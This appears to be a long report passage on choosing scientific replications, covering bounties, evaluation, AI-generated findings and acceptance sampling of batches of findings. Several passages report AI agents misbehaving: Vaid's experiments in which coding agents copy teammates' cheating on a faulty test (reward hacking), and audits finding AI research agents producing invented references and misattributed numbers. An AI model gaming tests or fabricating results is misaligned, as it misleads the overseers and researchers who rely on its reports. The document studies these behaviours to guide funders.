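**Bounties.** A bounty can reveal what a replication costs. Suppose a funder offers $30,000 for a replication with a stated sample size. It then raises the offer by $10,000 every three months until a team accepts or the offer reaches the funder's estimate of what the result is worth. The funder should let one team reserve the target for a fixed period so that two teams don't do the same work. Paying a third of the bounty in advance would help smaller laboratories compete.

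A funder must pay a team the same amount whether its replication succeeds or fails. The University of Bern's ERROR project pays reviewers to look for mistakes in published papers, and pays them more for serious ones. This works because other people can confirm the mistakes. A bonus for failed replications, however, would reward teams for running studies with low power.

For most funders, the best combination is probably a commissioned list, open nominations, and standing contracts with teams that can start quickly. Bounties could cover cheap studies such as online surveys. A small open call would also be worth keeping for specialists who know of a doubtful finding the committee has not noticed.

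A programme that pays for studies that both replicate a finding and extend it will get few replications of findings researchers doubt, because people usually want to extend findings they already believe. Combined studies do have the advantage of being easier to publish and attracting more researchers. Russell Van Gelder, an NIH adviser, also argued that replications that don't advance a field will only hold it back. A funder that supports combined studies should at least make the replication large enough to be informative on its own, and pay for the extension only after seeing the replication's result.

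### Recording whether the replications changed anything

A funder should also track what happens after each replication. The Dutch council has come closest to doing this. In 2021 it paid a separate team to study the replication process. The team followed 21 of the council's 24 projects and seven from other programmes, and had carried out 68 interviews by 2024. Among other things, it looked at how the replications affected the original research and the wider field. Such a study can reveal effects that citation counts miss, such as a laboratory quietly abandoning a project, but interviews with the replicators can't show how often that happens.

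The NIH's summary of its earlier schemes counts finished work, such as compounds tested and projects completed, but doesn't record whether anyone did anything differently as a result. Some of the agency's plans could help. *Proposed DPCPSI Reorganization and Replicability Initiatives* (Randolph, 2026) describes a proposed office that would develop measures of replication success. Bhattacharya also wants a journal for replications and null results, and a button in PubMed that would show what later studies found. In October the agency announced a PubMed tool called Linked Discoveries, which may serve this purpose.

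A funder can collect better evidence by asking, before each replication starts, who is expected to use the result and what they would do after a success or a failure. It can then ask the same people again one and three years after publication.

An evaluation of the programme also needs a comparison group, because the findings that funders choose differ from other findings. If 40 candidates are about equally good and there is money for 20, the funder could draw lots to decide which to fund and compare the two groups later. With 20 findings in each group, the comparison would detect only a very large difference in citations. Several years of draws, or several funders using the same measures, would give a much clearer answer.

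## Choosing targets when AI systems produce most findings

The largest of the NIH's plans for replication centres would have paid for at most 1,333 replications over five years. In September 2026 alone, researchers submitted 40,363 papers to arXiv, a preprint server. As AI systems produce more of these papers, a funder can still rank candidates by influence, uncertainty and cost, but it will have to estimate them differently. AI systems can mass-produce citations, so citation counts may become a less reliable measure of influence. Findings from one system can share the same error, so agreement among them is weaker evidence that they are right. Follow-up research that costs a few dollars is hardly worth protecting from a false finding. The best targets will usually be findings that a laboratory, company or government is about to act on.

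### How much AI research there is and how accurate it is

Monthly submissions to arXiv roughly doubled between September 2016 and September 2024, from 9,869 to 20,569, and almost doubled again in the next two years (Boboris, 2026, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*). In October 2026 arXiv began limiting each submitter to two papers a month, but it still received 42,000 papers that month (Times Higher Education, 2026, *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap*). The blogger telescoper (2026) had pointed out that the limit applies to whoever submits a paper, not to all its authors, so members of a large collaboration can take turns submitting.

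Conferences have had similar increases. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 papers for each of its 2025 and 2026 meetings. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* predicted 1,200 to 1,600 submissions for 2027 and limited each author to five papers. The public list of submissions has 1,665. Submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, rose from 12,000 to 60,000 in two years.

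These totals don't show how many of the findings came from AI systems. The Chinese news report *90%的生物医学论文有AI辅助迹象* (王, 2026) describes an estimate that 77% of biomedical papers published in 2025 contained AI-assisted writing, up from 52% in 2024. But tools that detect AI writing can't distinguish a paper an AI system wrote from one it only polished.

Formulaic papers based on public datasets are a clearer sign of mass production. According to another Chinese news report, *AI生成「無意義研究」湧入醫學期刊 審稿挑戰嚴峻* (康, 2026), the publisher Frontiers rejected more than 12,000 manuscripts in a year for being simple queries of public data, and over 3,000 of them used one US health survey, NHANES. Frontiers now requires such papers to include new experiments or data from the authors' own institution.

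*Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) measured the accuracy of an AI system that analyses a dataset, reads about 1,500 papers and writes reports, all within 12 hours. Scientists checked 102 statements from three of its reports without seeing the code or papers behind them, and supported 79.4%. They supported 85.5% of the statements from data analysis, 82.1% of those about the literature and 57.9% of interpretations that combined the two.

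These percentages imply only 19 interpretations, 11 of them accurate, so the last figure is very uncertain. It is also the most worrying, because other researchers are more likely to build on an interpretation than on a single number. The test was easier to pass than replication, since a chance pattern in the original data could pass if the scientists' own analysis also found it.

Other systems have made cruder mistakes. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery* (2026) cites a test by Beel and colleagues in which five of 12 automated experiments failed to run properly and four of the seven resulting papers contained wrong or invented numbers. In *Science One Framework*, Meng and Pfister (2026) audited 75 papers by five AI systems. In the worst case, 21% of the references were to papers that don't exist. Some papers described sophisticated algorithms when the code used a simple rule. The audit found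 no invented references in papers by Google's system, which looks up every reference, but Google also designed the audit.

*Beyond fabrication* (2026) examined nine AI research agents and found that most unsupported numbers were real results attached to the wrong experiment, measure or run, so a checker that only searches the agent's files for the number would pass nearly all of them. A stricter checker that traced each number to its source was reliable when it approved a claim, but most of the claims it couldn't approve were also traceable.

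Some research done by AI systems holds up well. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in language models, such as deception. The best methods also worked on a test that the agents had not optimised for, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Feige (2026), in *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences*, writes that AI is more frequently producing work good enough for major theory conferences almost entirely by itself. A funder therefore shouldn't reject findings just because an AI system produced them.

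### Lower priors and wider searches

People tend to test the hypotheses they find most promising, whereas an AI system can test every hypothesis a dataset allows. Suppose it tests 100,000 hypotheses, of which 1% are true, with 80% power and a 5% significance threshold. It will report 800 true findings and 4,950 false ones, so each finding has a 14% chance of being true. The earlier example of 1,000 hypotheses produced only a tenth as many true findings, but they made up 80 of the 125 reported, or 64%.

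Confirming those true findings by replication is expensive. If a funder replicates 100 of the system's findings at random for $75,000 each, with 80% power, it will confirm about 11 true ones, or roughly $675,000 per confirmation. With the findings from the earlier example, each confirmation would cost about $146,000.

An easier first step is to hold back part of the data and test each finding on it. If this second test has the same power and threshold as the first, 640 true findings and about 248 false ones will pass, so the chance that a finding is true rises from 14% to 72% among those that pass. The system must not see the held-out data beforehand, or it could search for results that fit both parts. The test cannot reveal flaws in data collection.

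AI systems can also try many analyses of a single hypothesis, which can raise the false-positive rate well above the 5% that the usual threshold implies. Funders should ask how many hypotheses and analyses a system tried, but they don't need journals to publish every null result. In McElreath and Smaldino's model, leaving negative results for new hypotheses unpublished either made the published record more trustworthy or had almost no effect, although hiding failed replications made it less trustworthy.

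### What the replication should repeat

Replicating an AI system's finding by rerunning the system on new data can confirm a false result, as Biau (2026) shows in *The Random Analyst*. In one example, a system has 100 observations and can choose among 2,981 analyses, each of which would be accurate on average if chosen in advance. The true effect is zero, but the system reports the largest estimate, so the average reported effect is 0.354 standard deviations.

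Repeating the whole search on new data will produce almost the same wrong answer. The reported estimates vary by only about 0.033 from one search to the next, compared with 0.100 for an analysis chosen in advance. They vary this little even though two searches have a 1 in 2,981 chance of choosing the same analysis. So close agreement between two searches is no evidence that their answer is right.

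The example exaggerates the problem because it treats the analyses as independent. Analyses of one real dataset overlap, and Biau finds that the size of the error then depends on how much their results can differ, not just on how many analyses there are. Whether or not the analyses overlap, the remedy is to take the one that the system reported and run it on independent data.

Replicating a machine learning idea should usually mean writing new code for it. In *The Implementation Lottery*, Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had AI agents make 3,048 attempts, across 31 tasks, to implement ideas for improving a standard prediction program. In the main follow-up, the team chose the best idea based on five implementations of each, then compared its winning code with 12 new implementations of it.

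| Type of agent | Gain from the winning code | Gain from new code for the same idea |
|---|---|---|
| Limited number of steps | 0.48 points | 0.10 points |
| Free to read and edit files | 0.80 points | 0.35 points |

The figures in the first column are reliable for anyone who wants to use the winning program, but those building on the idea should expect the figures in the second. A few tasks produced most of the average differences, and the study made these comparisons with only one family of AI models, so the exact sizes may not apply elsewhere.

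Rerunning the original program would have revealed little. Between 69% and 83% of the programs had exactly the same accuracy in all three training runs, which differed only in their random starting points. Ning and colleagues calculated that the best use of a fixed budget is to run as many programs as possible once each, unless writing a program costs about ten times as much as a training run.

### Measuring influence without citations

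A new finding has no citations, but AI systems could soon generate as many as its producer wants. Candidate A in the earlier example, with a sample of 40, had an RVCn of 3.16. If 200 AI-written papers cited a new study with the same sample size, its score would be 200 / √40, or 31.6. A funder can make the score harder to inflate by counting the organisations that use a finding instead of the papers that cite it, so that a company with 10,000 papers counts once.

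Cheap research also shrinks the savings in Dworkin's model. In his most valuable example, the expected saving was $583,000. If an AI system can write each follow-up paper for $100 instead of $300,000, that saving falls to about $190. With the same 33% chance of overturning the finding, a $75,000 replication would have to redirect the work of nearly 2,300 papers to cover its cost.

The calculation changes when later work includes experiments or decisions that remain expensive. AI systems may build on a finding within days, so a laboratory could start a project based on a long chain of unchecked results. If the project relies on five findings, each with an independent 80% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is only 33%.

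To find the weak points in these chains, a funder needs a record of which findings depend on which others, directly or through intermediate results. It can then estimate:

**expected waste = chance that the finding is false × cost of all the work that depends on it**

The figures below are invented for illustration. Each AI analysis costs $20 and each laboratory project $200,000.

| | Finding E | Finding F |
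|---|---|---|
| Findings that use it directly | 40 | 3 |
| AI analyses that depend on it in any way | 50 | 600 |
| Laboratory projects that depend on it | 0 | 2 |
| Chance that it is false | 50% | 20% |
| **Expected waste** | **$500** | **$82,400** |

E is more doubtful and more popular, but only F could justify a $75,000 replication. Nearly all the value of replicating F comes from the two laboratory projects. The funder should tell those laboratories about the replication before it starts, because they can avoid the waste only by waiting for the result.

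### Errors that findings share

If an AI system mishandles missing data, it may do so in every paper it writes. A replication of one finding then provides information about the others. Statisticians describe how closely such results go together with a correlation, ρ, which is 0 if each finding succeeds or fails independently and 1 if they all succeed or fail together. When a funder replicates *n* findings from one system, they tell it as much about AI research in general as this many independent findings:

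**effective sample size = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)**

For 100 findings from one system and a correlation ρ of 0.2, the effective sample size is 100 / 20.8, or about 5. Replicating more findings from the same system hardly helps, because the effective sample size cannot exceed 1 / ρ, which is 5 here. The table shows what a funder could learn by spreading 100 replications over more systems, assuming half of all AI findings replicate.

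| Systems | Replications per system | Effective sample size | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 5 | ±45 points |
| 10 | 10 | 36 | ±16 points |
| 20 | 5 | 56 | ±13 points |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | ±10 points |

A funder that cares about only one AI system can estimate its replication rate by testing 100 of its findings chosen at random, but even the first result is informative. If the average replication rate is 50% and outcomes for findings from the same system have a correlation of 0.2, one failure lowers the expected rate for the system's other findings to 40%, and one success raises it to 60%. A funder choosing among otherwise similar candidates should therefore start with a finding from a widely used system that nobody has tested.

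The correlation of 0.2 is an assumption. A funder could estimate the real figure by measuring how much more replication rates differ between systems than chance would explain. It should also look for other sources of shared error, such as two companies' systems running on the same language model or thousands of papers using the same health survey.

AI agents can also copy bad practices from one another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents had to write code for problems that included a faulty test, which they could pass only by breaking the rules. Agents that saw the system accept a teammate's cheating cheated 94% of the time, compared with 4% for agents that saw only honest work. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

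Cheating did not always spread. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, and none of 3,055 agents in the networks cheated on a second problem. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and all the tasks were programming problems, so we don't know how often cheating spreads in research. But if research agents share their work, a funder should not assume that their findings are independent.

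Vaid's results also suggest that marking a finding "failed to replicate" may not stop AI systems from using it. Adding a note that an audit had reversed a cheat's acceptance reduced copying only from 96% to 68%. Specific warnings worked better when the cheat had not been accepted. With one cheater on the team, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 did after an honest agent named the faulty test and the rule, and 2 did after a second warning. A notice about a failed replication should therefore explain what is wrong with the finding.

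### Cheap checks don't make laboratories cheaper

AI agents can now do many of the checks that come before a replication. *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (2026) divided the findings of 20 papers into 2,190 claims, and its agents reproduced 77% of the claims. In *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026), agents ran 62,409 alternative analyses for 323 finance papers. But the agents' own work needed checking. An AI auditor examined the reproductions of 271 papers and found at least a minor error or an unexplained mismatch in 201.

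Cheaper code checks will hardly increase the number of replications in fields that need new participants or laboratory work. Suppose a funder has $5 million and 10,000 AI-generated findings, and each replication costs $75,000. If the funder checks the code for every finding at $50 each, it can afford 60 replications. If each check costs $5, it can afford 66, which still leaves more than 99% of the findings unreplicated.

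Machine learning is an exception, because an AI agent can often run the new experiment as well. A funder in that field might replicate every finding that anyone wants to use.

### Whether AI systems can judge research proposals

With 10,000 candidates, a funder might want a language model to choose the most worthwhile replications. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested a similar skill by giving models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asking which one experienced researchers preferred. The best model agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another experienced researcher. With only 92 pairs, the model's score has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the model may have done little better than guessing.

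A model's verdict can also depend heavily on the wording of the prompt. In *SoundnessBench* (2026), an older model, LLaMA-3.3-70B, identified only 5.4% of the proposals that experts considered unsound. A harsher prompt raised this to 55.6% but lowered the share of sound proposals identified as sound from 100% to 74.4%.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI-written proposals with the papers researchers later published in the same four areas of computing. The AI agents were fairly good at finding the directions researchers would pursue but much worse at matching their concrete approaches. Some of the agents' unusual choices might have been good, since the benchmark measures similarity to human researchers, not whether a proposal would succeed.

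Tong and colleagues found that models did much better at predicting which of two papers would have more citations. That skill will be less useful if AI systems write most of the citations. For now, a funder could use models to collect facts about candidate findings, such as their sample sizes and which projects depend on them, and leave the final choice to people. It could also let a model pick a few targets and see whether they turn out more useful than the ones people chose.

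### Treating unchecked findings as hypotheses

If most AI-generated findings are false and hardly any will be replicated, perhaps everyone should treat them as hypotheses. Nobody would need to replicate a finding until they wanted to use it. This extends Lewandowsky and Oberauer's view that unreplicated findings should be treated as provisional. It is a good default because it costs almost nothing and avoids spending $75,000 to refute a claim that nobody believed.

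But a single label doesn't show how likely each finding is to be true. In the example of 100,000 hypotheses, an untested hypothesis has a 1% chance of being true, a significant finding 14%, and a finding that also passes a test on held-out data 72%. A laboratory choosing its next experiment should treat the three differently. The label would be more useful with a probability attached, and estimating that probability requires some replications chosen at random.

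People and AI systems may also ignore the label. Many of Vaid's agents copied cheats that were recorded as rejected, and researchers often keep citing papers that have failed to replicate. Leaving replication to users also works badly when a finding has many of them. If 20 laboratories would each lose $10,000 from relying on a false finding, none has enough reason to pay for a $75,000 replication, although together they could lose $200,000. Funders should concentrate on replicating findings that carry these shared risks and leave most others as hypotheses.

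### A revised procedure

For a large pool of AI-generated findings, a funder could adapt the earlier methods as follows:

1. Ask producers for their data, code and logs, the number of hypotheses and analyses they tried, and the earlier findings they relied on. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery* cites an experiment in which audits of AI-written papers were 53.7% accurate from the paper alone and 81.5% accurate with such records. NeurIPS (2026), a machine-learning conference, already asks for an audit trail when position papers show heavy AI involvement.
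2. Run cheap computational checks. Remove findings with decisive errors, but keep those that nobody could verify as hypotheses.
3. Where possible, test the reported analysis on data that the system has never seen.
4. Group the remaining findings by AI system, underlying model and dataset. Replicate a few from each group at random, and use the results to set the prior for the rest.
5. Rank the others by what people would lose by acting on them if they were false, how likely that is, and what a replication would cost.
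6. Fix one analysis before each replication, and give the work to a team that doesn't use the original code or AI system.
7. Send the result to everyone whose work depends on the finding, and explain any fault. Where possible, pause AI projects that build on it until the replication is finished.

Suppose the funder has $5 million and 10,000 findings, 500 from each of 20 systems. Checking every finding at $20 each costs $200,000, which leaves enough for 64 replications. The funder could use 40 of them to replicate two randomly chosen findings from each system. If results from the same system have a correlation of 0.2, these 40 replications give about as much information as 33 independent ones, and the margin of error for the overall replication rate is about 17 percentage points. The other 24 replications can go to the findings with the most at stake.

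Replicating two of a system's findings can help a funder decide what to check next, even though two results are too few to estimate the system's replication rate precisely. If both replications fail, the expected replication rate for the system's other findings falls from 50% to about 33% under a standard statistical model. The funder could then test a larger sample to decide whether to reject the whole batch, or pay someone to look for a common fault in the system's code.

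## Accepting or rejecting AI-generated findings in batches

If two replications from one AI system both fail, a funder may want to test more of the system's findings before accepting or rejecting the whole batch. Manufacturers have made such decisions for nearly a century using acceptance sampling, in which they inspect a random sample of a batch and accept or reject all of it based on the number of defects. With about 35 replications, a funder could usually tell a batch in which 10% of findings are false from one in which 40% are, whether the batch contains 1,000 findings or 100,000. But the funder would not learn which findings in an accepted batch are false, and at $75,000 per replication the test would cost $2.6 million. Nobody seems to have tried acceptance sampling on research findings yet.

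### A rule for judging a batch

Harold Dodge and Harry Romig developed the method at Bell Telephone Laboratories in the late 1920s and early 1930s. NIST's *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, a page in the US standards agency's handbook, explains why the military used it for bullets in the Second World War. Testing a bullet destroys it, so the military couldn't test them all, but shipping them untested risked malfunctions in battle. Replicating a finding doesn't destroy it, but NIST's other two reasons for sampling still apply: checking everything would cost too much and take too long. The military's plans later became the basis of an international standard, ISO 2859-1.

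A sampling plan for findings consists of two numbers, and it can go wrong in two ways:

- **Sample size (n):** how many findings the funder draws at random and replicates.
- **Acceptance number (c):** the largest number of failed replications at which the funder still accepts the batch.
- **Producer's risk:** the chance of rejecting a good batch.
- **Consumer's risk:** the chance of accepting a bad batch.

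The funder must first decide what counts as good and bad. Suppose it is content with a batch in which 10% of findings are false but wants to keep out one in which 40% are. It replicates 20 findings and accepts the batch if no more than four fail. If replications never gave a wrong answer, the binomial formula would give the chance of acceptance:

**chance of acceptance = sum, for k from 0 to c, of (n choose k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)**

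Here *p* is the share of findings that are false, and "n choose k" is the number of ways to pick *k* findings from *n*. For the good batch, the chances of zero, one, two, three and four failures are 12%, 27%, 29%, 19% and 9%, so the funder accepts it 96% of the time. The producer's risk, which is the chance of rejecting the good batch, is therefore 4%. The consumer's risk, which is the chance of accepting the bad batch, is 5%. *Attribute Sampling Plans*, a textbook chapter, gives 5% and 10% as the standard values for these two risks.

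The formula does not depend on batch size, which makes the method attractive for AI systems that produce thousands of findings. It is accurate as long as the sample is less than about a tenth of the batch. For smaller batches, *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* (Klie, Haladjian and colleagues, 2024) recommends the hypergeometric distribution, which accounts for batch size and often allows a smaller sample.

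### When replications give wrong answers

Real replications sometimes fail for true findings and succeed for false ones. With 90% power and a 5% false-positive rate, 10% of true findings and 95% of false ones will fail:

**share of replications that fail = (1 − p) × (1 − power) + p × (1 − false-positive rate)**

In the good batch, the expected share of replications that fail is 0.9 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 18.5%, nearly twice the share of findings that are false. In the bad batch it is 44%. The plan is now much too strict. With these failure rates, the binomial formula gives the funder a 69% chance of accepting the good batch and a 2% chance of accepting the bad one.

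Raising the acceptance number from four to six would fix most of the producer's risk, since the funder would accept the good batch 94% of the time. But it would also accept the bad one 15% of the time. To reduce both risks, it needs more replications. Klie and colleagues describe a simple search for the smallest plan that works:

1. Start with an acceptance number of zero.
2. Find the largest sample at which good batches still pass often enough.
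3. Find the smallest sample at which bad batches pass rarely enough.
4. If the smallest sample is no larger than the largest, use it. Otherwise, raise the acceptance number by one and repeat.

Suppose the funder wants to accept at least 95% of good batches and at most 5% of bad ones. With an acceptance number of nine, the first condition allows at most 31 replications and the second requires at least 32. With an acceptance number of ten, both conditions hold at exactly 35 replications. The table gives the plan's operating curve, which is the chance of accepting a batch at different shares of false findings.

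| Findings that are false | n = 20, c = 4, perfect replications | n = 20, c = 4, real replications | n = 35, c = 10, real replications |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 96% | over 99% |
| 10% | 96% | 69% | 95% |
| 20% | 63% | 34% | 66% |
| 30% | 24% | 11% | 25% |
| 40% | 5% | 2% | 5% |

The extra 15 replications almost exactly restore the original curve. At $75,000 each, they add $1.1 million to the cost.

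The new plan works only if the funder knows the power of its replications. If the power is really 80%, the funder will accept the good batch 64% of the time instead of 95%. With 65% power, which SCORE's median sample has for detecting a correlation of 0.10, a plan with the same two risks would need about 80 replications.

Health researchers have run into the same problem. Fulcher, Clisbee and colleagues (2022), in *Adapting Lot Quality Assurance Sampling to accommodate imperfect diagnostic tests*, planned to classify Haitian hospitals by whether many or few of their staff had COVID-19 antibodies. For the largest hospital, they would have needed to sample 60 people with a perfect test, but 149 with a test that was right 90% of the time, both for people with antibodies and for people without them. In simulations, using the imperfect test with the plan designed for a perfect one misclassified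 86% of samples at one of the two thresholds. (The paper describes these as high-prevalence hospitals classified as low, but its formulas imply the reverse, because false positives make antibodies look more common.) Even with the corrected plan, a small error in the test's assumed accuracy mattered. If the test correctly cleared 89% of people without antibodies instead of 90%, one of the error rates rose from 10% to 16%. The team decided not to use the method in Haiti because they knew too little about the test's accuracy.

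A funder could avoid this problem by basing its standard on the share of findings that would replicate instead of the share that are true. It might, for example, aim to accept batches in which at least 80% of findings would replicate under a stated protocol. It would then not need to know the power, but it would have to use the same protocol for every producer.

A funder should also check that the standard is reasonable. The 35-replication plan would reject about 99% of batches of published social-science papers with SCORE's replication rate. A funder that applied the plan only to AI systems would hold them to a much higher standard than human researchers.

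Stricter standards quickly become unaffordable. Telling a batch with 10% false findings from one with 20% would take roughly 260 replications, or $19.5 million. For rarer errors, *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives a benchmark from safety testing. If 1% of an AI model's answers are harmful, a tester needs 299 prompts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. A funder could not use the same rule for findings, because even if all 299 were true, about 30 would fail replication by chance.

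### What accepting or rejecting a batch does not do

If a funder accepts a batch of 1,000 findings of which 10% are false, the 980 or so that it didn't replicate still contain about 98 false ones, and nobody knows which they are.

Factories often deal with rejected batches by inspecting every remaining item and replacing the defective ones. This limits the share of defects in everything they ship, known as the average outgoing quality:

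**average outgoing quality = chance of acceptance × p × (N − n) / N**

Here *N* is the size of the batch. For batches of 1,000, the original plan and perfect replications, the results are:

| Findings that are false on arrival | Chance of acceptance | False findings after inspection |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 96% | 9.4% |
| 18% | 72% | 12.6% |
| 40% | 5% | 2.0% |

The worst batches end up with the smallest share of false findings, because the factory nearly always inspects them in full. Whatever share of findings is false on arrival, the average share after inspection never exceeds about 12.6%.

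A funder cannot offer this guarantee, because replicating the other 980 findings in a rejected batch would cost $73.5 million. Without full inspection, sampling helps only by keeping out batches that are worse than others. If an AI system produces 20% false findings in every batch, the accepted batches will also contain 20%, and the funder will have paid to reject batches that were no worse than the ones it accepted. If half of all batches have 10% false findings and half have 40%, the 35-replication plan reduces the share of false findings from 25% across all batches to about 11% in the accepted ones. So a funder should use the method when it suspects that quality varies a lot between systems or topics.

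Rejecting a batch also discards true findings. A batch of 1,000 with 40% false findings contains 600 true ones. The funder could instead label all the findings hypotheses and replicate only those that someone wants to act on. Or it could ask the producer to test every finding on data that the AI system was never given. With 80% power and a 5% significance threshold, 480 true findings and 20 false ones would pass, so only 4% of those that passed would be false. The funder could then sample from these again. This would cost far less than replicating the whole batch.

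The funder should not accept resubmissions of an unchanged batch. A bad batch has about a 5% chance of passing each time, so over 20 attempts, each with a fresh sample, it has a 61% chance of passing at least once.

Users can also read too much into acceptance. It is good evidence that far fewer than 40% of the findings are false, but not that only 10% are, because a batch with 20% false findings passes two times out of three. NIST stresses that the method is for deciding whether to accept a batch, not for estimating its quality. This narrower aim keeps the sample small. Klie and colleagues found that the method needed up to 50% fewer checks than estimating an error rate.

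Acceptance is even weaker evidence when a single false finding would do harm. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, studied AI-written documents that a reviewer accepts if a few randomly chosen claims are all correct. They counted a document as reliable only if it contained no false claims, and assumed that each document had a 50% chance of being reliable before the check. When the reviewer checked five claims and each unreliable document contained two false ones, increasing the length from 10 claims to 80 raised the share of unreliable documents that passed from 22% to 88%. The chance that an accepted document was reliable fell from 82% to 53%. To keep that chance at 80% or higher, the reviewer would have to check 5 claims in a 10-claim document and 40 in an 80-claim document.

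Batch size mattered in this test because the number of false claims stayed at two as the documents grew, which made the false claims harder to find. When 20% of the claims were false at every length, the chance of reliability fell only from 82% to 76%. A funder can therefore use a sample of fixed size to limit the share of false findings in a batch, but not to show that a large batch has none.

### What belongs in a batch

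The textbook chapter quotes a definition of a batch as material produced "under conditions that are considered uniform". For AI-generated findings, that means the same system, version, method and field.

Mixing different kinds of findings in one batch can hide a high error rate in one kind. Suppose that 40% of a system's 1,000 findings about drug effects are false, and the producer adds 3,000 findings that are true but trivial. Only 10% of the combined batch is false, so the funder will accept it 95% of the time, although it would have accepted the drug findings alone only 5% of the time. An honest producer could mix findings this way by accident, so the funder should define the batches itself before it sees any results.

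Shared errors make one system's results a poor guide to other systems, but they matter less here because the funder only wants to know how many findings in this batch are false. A random draw can estimate that even if all the false findings are false for the same reason. But the funder must draw findings individually, not by dataset. Picking three datasets and replicating a dozen findings from each would be cheaper, but findings from one dataset may share errors, which would reduce the effective sample size. Health surveys that sample whole schools or villages have the same problem. *Two-stage lot quality assurance sampling framework for monitoring and evaluation* shows how to account for both this clustering and imperfect tests.

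Results from one version of a system do not carry over to the next. The sample was drawn so that every finding in the batch had a known chance of selection, but it could not include findings from the new version. An update might fix an old fault or introduce a new one. Even without an update, a system that moves from survey data to genetics may start making different mistakes.

The producer should use the failed replications to improve its system, but the funder then needs a fresh sample. In a related setting, *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) requires developers to freeze a system before anyone examines the audit results, and forbids using those results to tune the system that the audit certifies.

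Findings also differ in importance, which the sampling formula does not take into account. NIST quotes Dodge's 1942 advice to inspect important characteristics more and to inspect less where past quality has been good. The simplest way to follow the first part is to split the batch. If 10 of 1,000 findings are about to guide expensive laboratory projects, the funder could replicate all 10 and apply the sampling plan to the other 990. Sampling important findings more often and counting all the failures together would not work, because the formula assumes that every finding is equally likely to be selected.

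### Stopping early and adjusting to a producer's record

A funder can save money by running replications one at a time and stopping once the decision is certain. Under the 35-replication plan, it can reject the batch at the 11th failure or accept it at the 25th success. On average, this takes about 25 replications for the bad batch and 30 for the good one.

Double sampling can reduce the number of inspections further. The textbook chapter compares a single sample of 134 items from a batch of 1,000 with a plan that starts with a sample of 88. The inspector accepts the batch if the first sample has at most one defect, rejects it if there are four or more, and takes a second sample of 88 if there are two or three. The two plans have similar risks, but when 1% of items are defective, double sampling requires inspecting a little over 100 items on average.

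These savings depend on quick results. According to the chapter, double sampling is hard to use even for food tests that take two or three days. If each round of replications takes a year, a funder would usually do better to run all the replications at once.

Dodge's advice about past quality leads to switching rules, under which inspection becomes stricter after a bad batch. In the simplest scheme, the funder moves to a tightened plan after rejecting a batch and returns to the normal plan after accepting one. If a producer's quality stays the same, the share of its batches that the funder accepts in the long run is:

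**share accepted = T / (1 − M + T)**

*M* is the chance of acceptance under the normal plan, and *T* is the chance under the tightened plan. Suppose both plans use 35 replications, but the normal plan allows ten failures and the tightened plan allows eight.

| Findings that are false | Normal plan | Tightened plan | Switching between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95% | 81% | 95% |
| 20% | 66% | 37% | 52% |
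| 40% | 5% | 1% | 1% |

Switching barely affects good producers, but it lowers the acceptance rate for mediocre and bad ones without extra replications. It also gives producers a reason to improve, much as random audits might.

Producers with a good record can earn reduced inspection. For one common type of batch, ISO 2859-1 cuts the sample from 125 items to 50. A funder might go from 35 replications to 20 with an acceptance number of six, which would save $1.1 million per batch but triple the consumer's risk to 15%. A new version of an AI system should return to normal inspection until it has its own good record. If developers release new versions every few months, few systems will keep reduced inspection for long.

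### Where people have tried it

The nearest precedent is in public health, where researchers began using acceptance sampling in the 1980s under the name lot quality assurance sampling. A batch is usually a district or a clinic's catchment area, and a defect might be a child who has missed a vaccine. *Review of Lot Quality Assurance Sampling, Methodology and its Application* (Rath and Solanki, 2019) describes a rule that India's programme against insect-borne diseases uses. Surveyors visit 19 randomly chosen people in an area and judge coverage satisfactory if at least 13 have received the service.

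Rath and Solanki warn that when planners design this rule to separate areas with 50% coverage from areas with 80%, they can safely conclude only that an area that passes has at least 50%, though people often assume it has 80%. Rath and Solanki also show that fine distinctions quickly become impractical. Separating 70% coverage of antenatal care from 80% would take a sample of 156 women per health centre, out of perhaps 330 who were eligible, whereas separating 65% from 90% would take 20.

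A plan for HIV clinics in Malawi is closer to checking research, because it samples records. *Improving data quality and supervision of antiretroviral therapy sites in Malawi* evaluated a system in which supervisors would compare 76 randomly chosen treatment cards at each clinic with the clinic's register. If seven or more didn't match, they would review all the clinic's records. Checking a card takes little time, so supervisors can review every record at a rejected clinic and correct the errors. A funder who can replicate only a few findings can't do the same for a rejected batch.

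American lawyers already check samples of AI output when they use AI to find relevant documents among millions. *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, by Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, describes how they use these checks to defend the results in court. One method, the elusion test, samples the documents that the system rejected as irrelevant to estimate how many relevant ones it missed. For computer code, tianpan.co's *Acceptance Sampling for Agent Output* (2026) proposes treating a week's changes from one automated workflow as a batch, but says that almost nobody in AI engineering has adopted the idea.

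The closest examples in science do not involve accepting or rejecting a batch of findings. *A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction* (2026) describes a language model that collected facts about plants and animals from published sources. Its developers sampled 400 entries from one model version's output, and the first author approved all of the first 50. The other 350 had no ratings, and the sample included only entries in which the model had high confidence. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026) proposes a protocol for auditing AI research agents and includes a sampling test with 96 fresh runs. The protocol assesses an agent's performance on set tasks, not a collection of findings.

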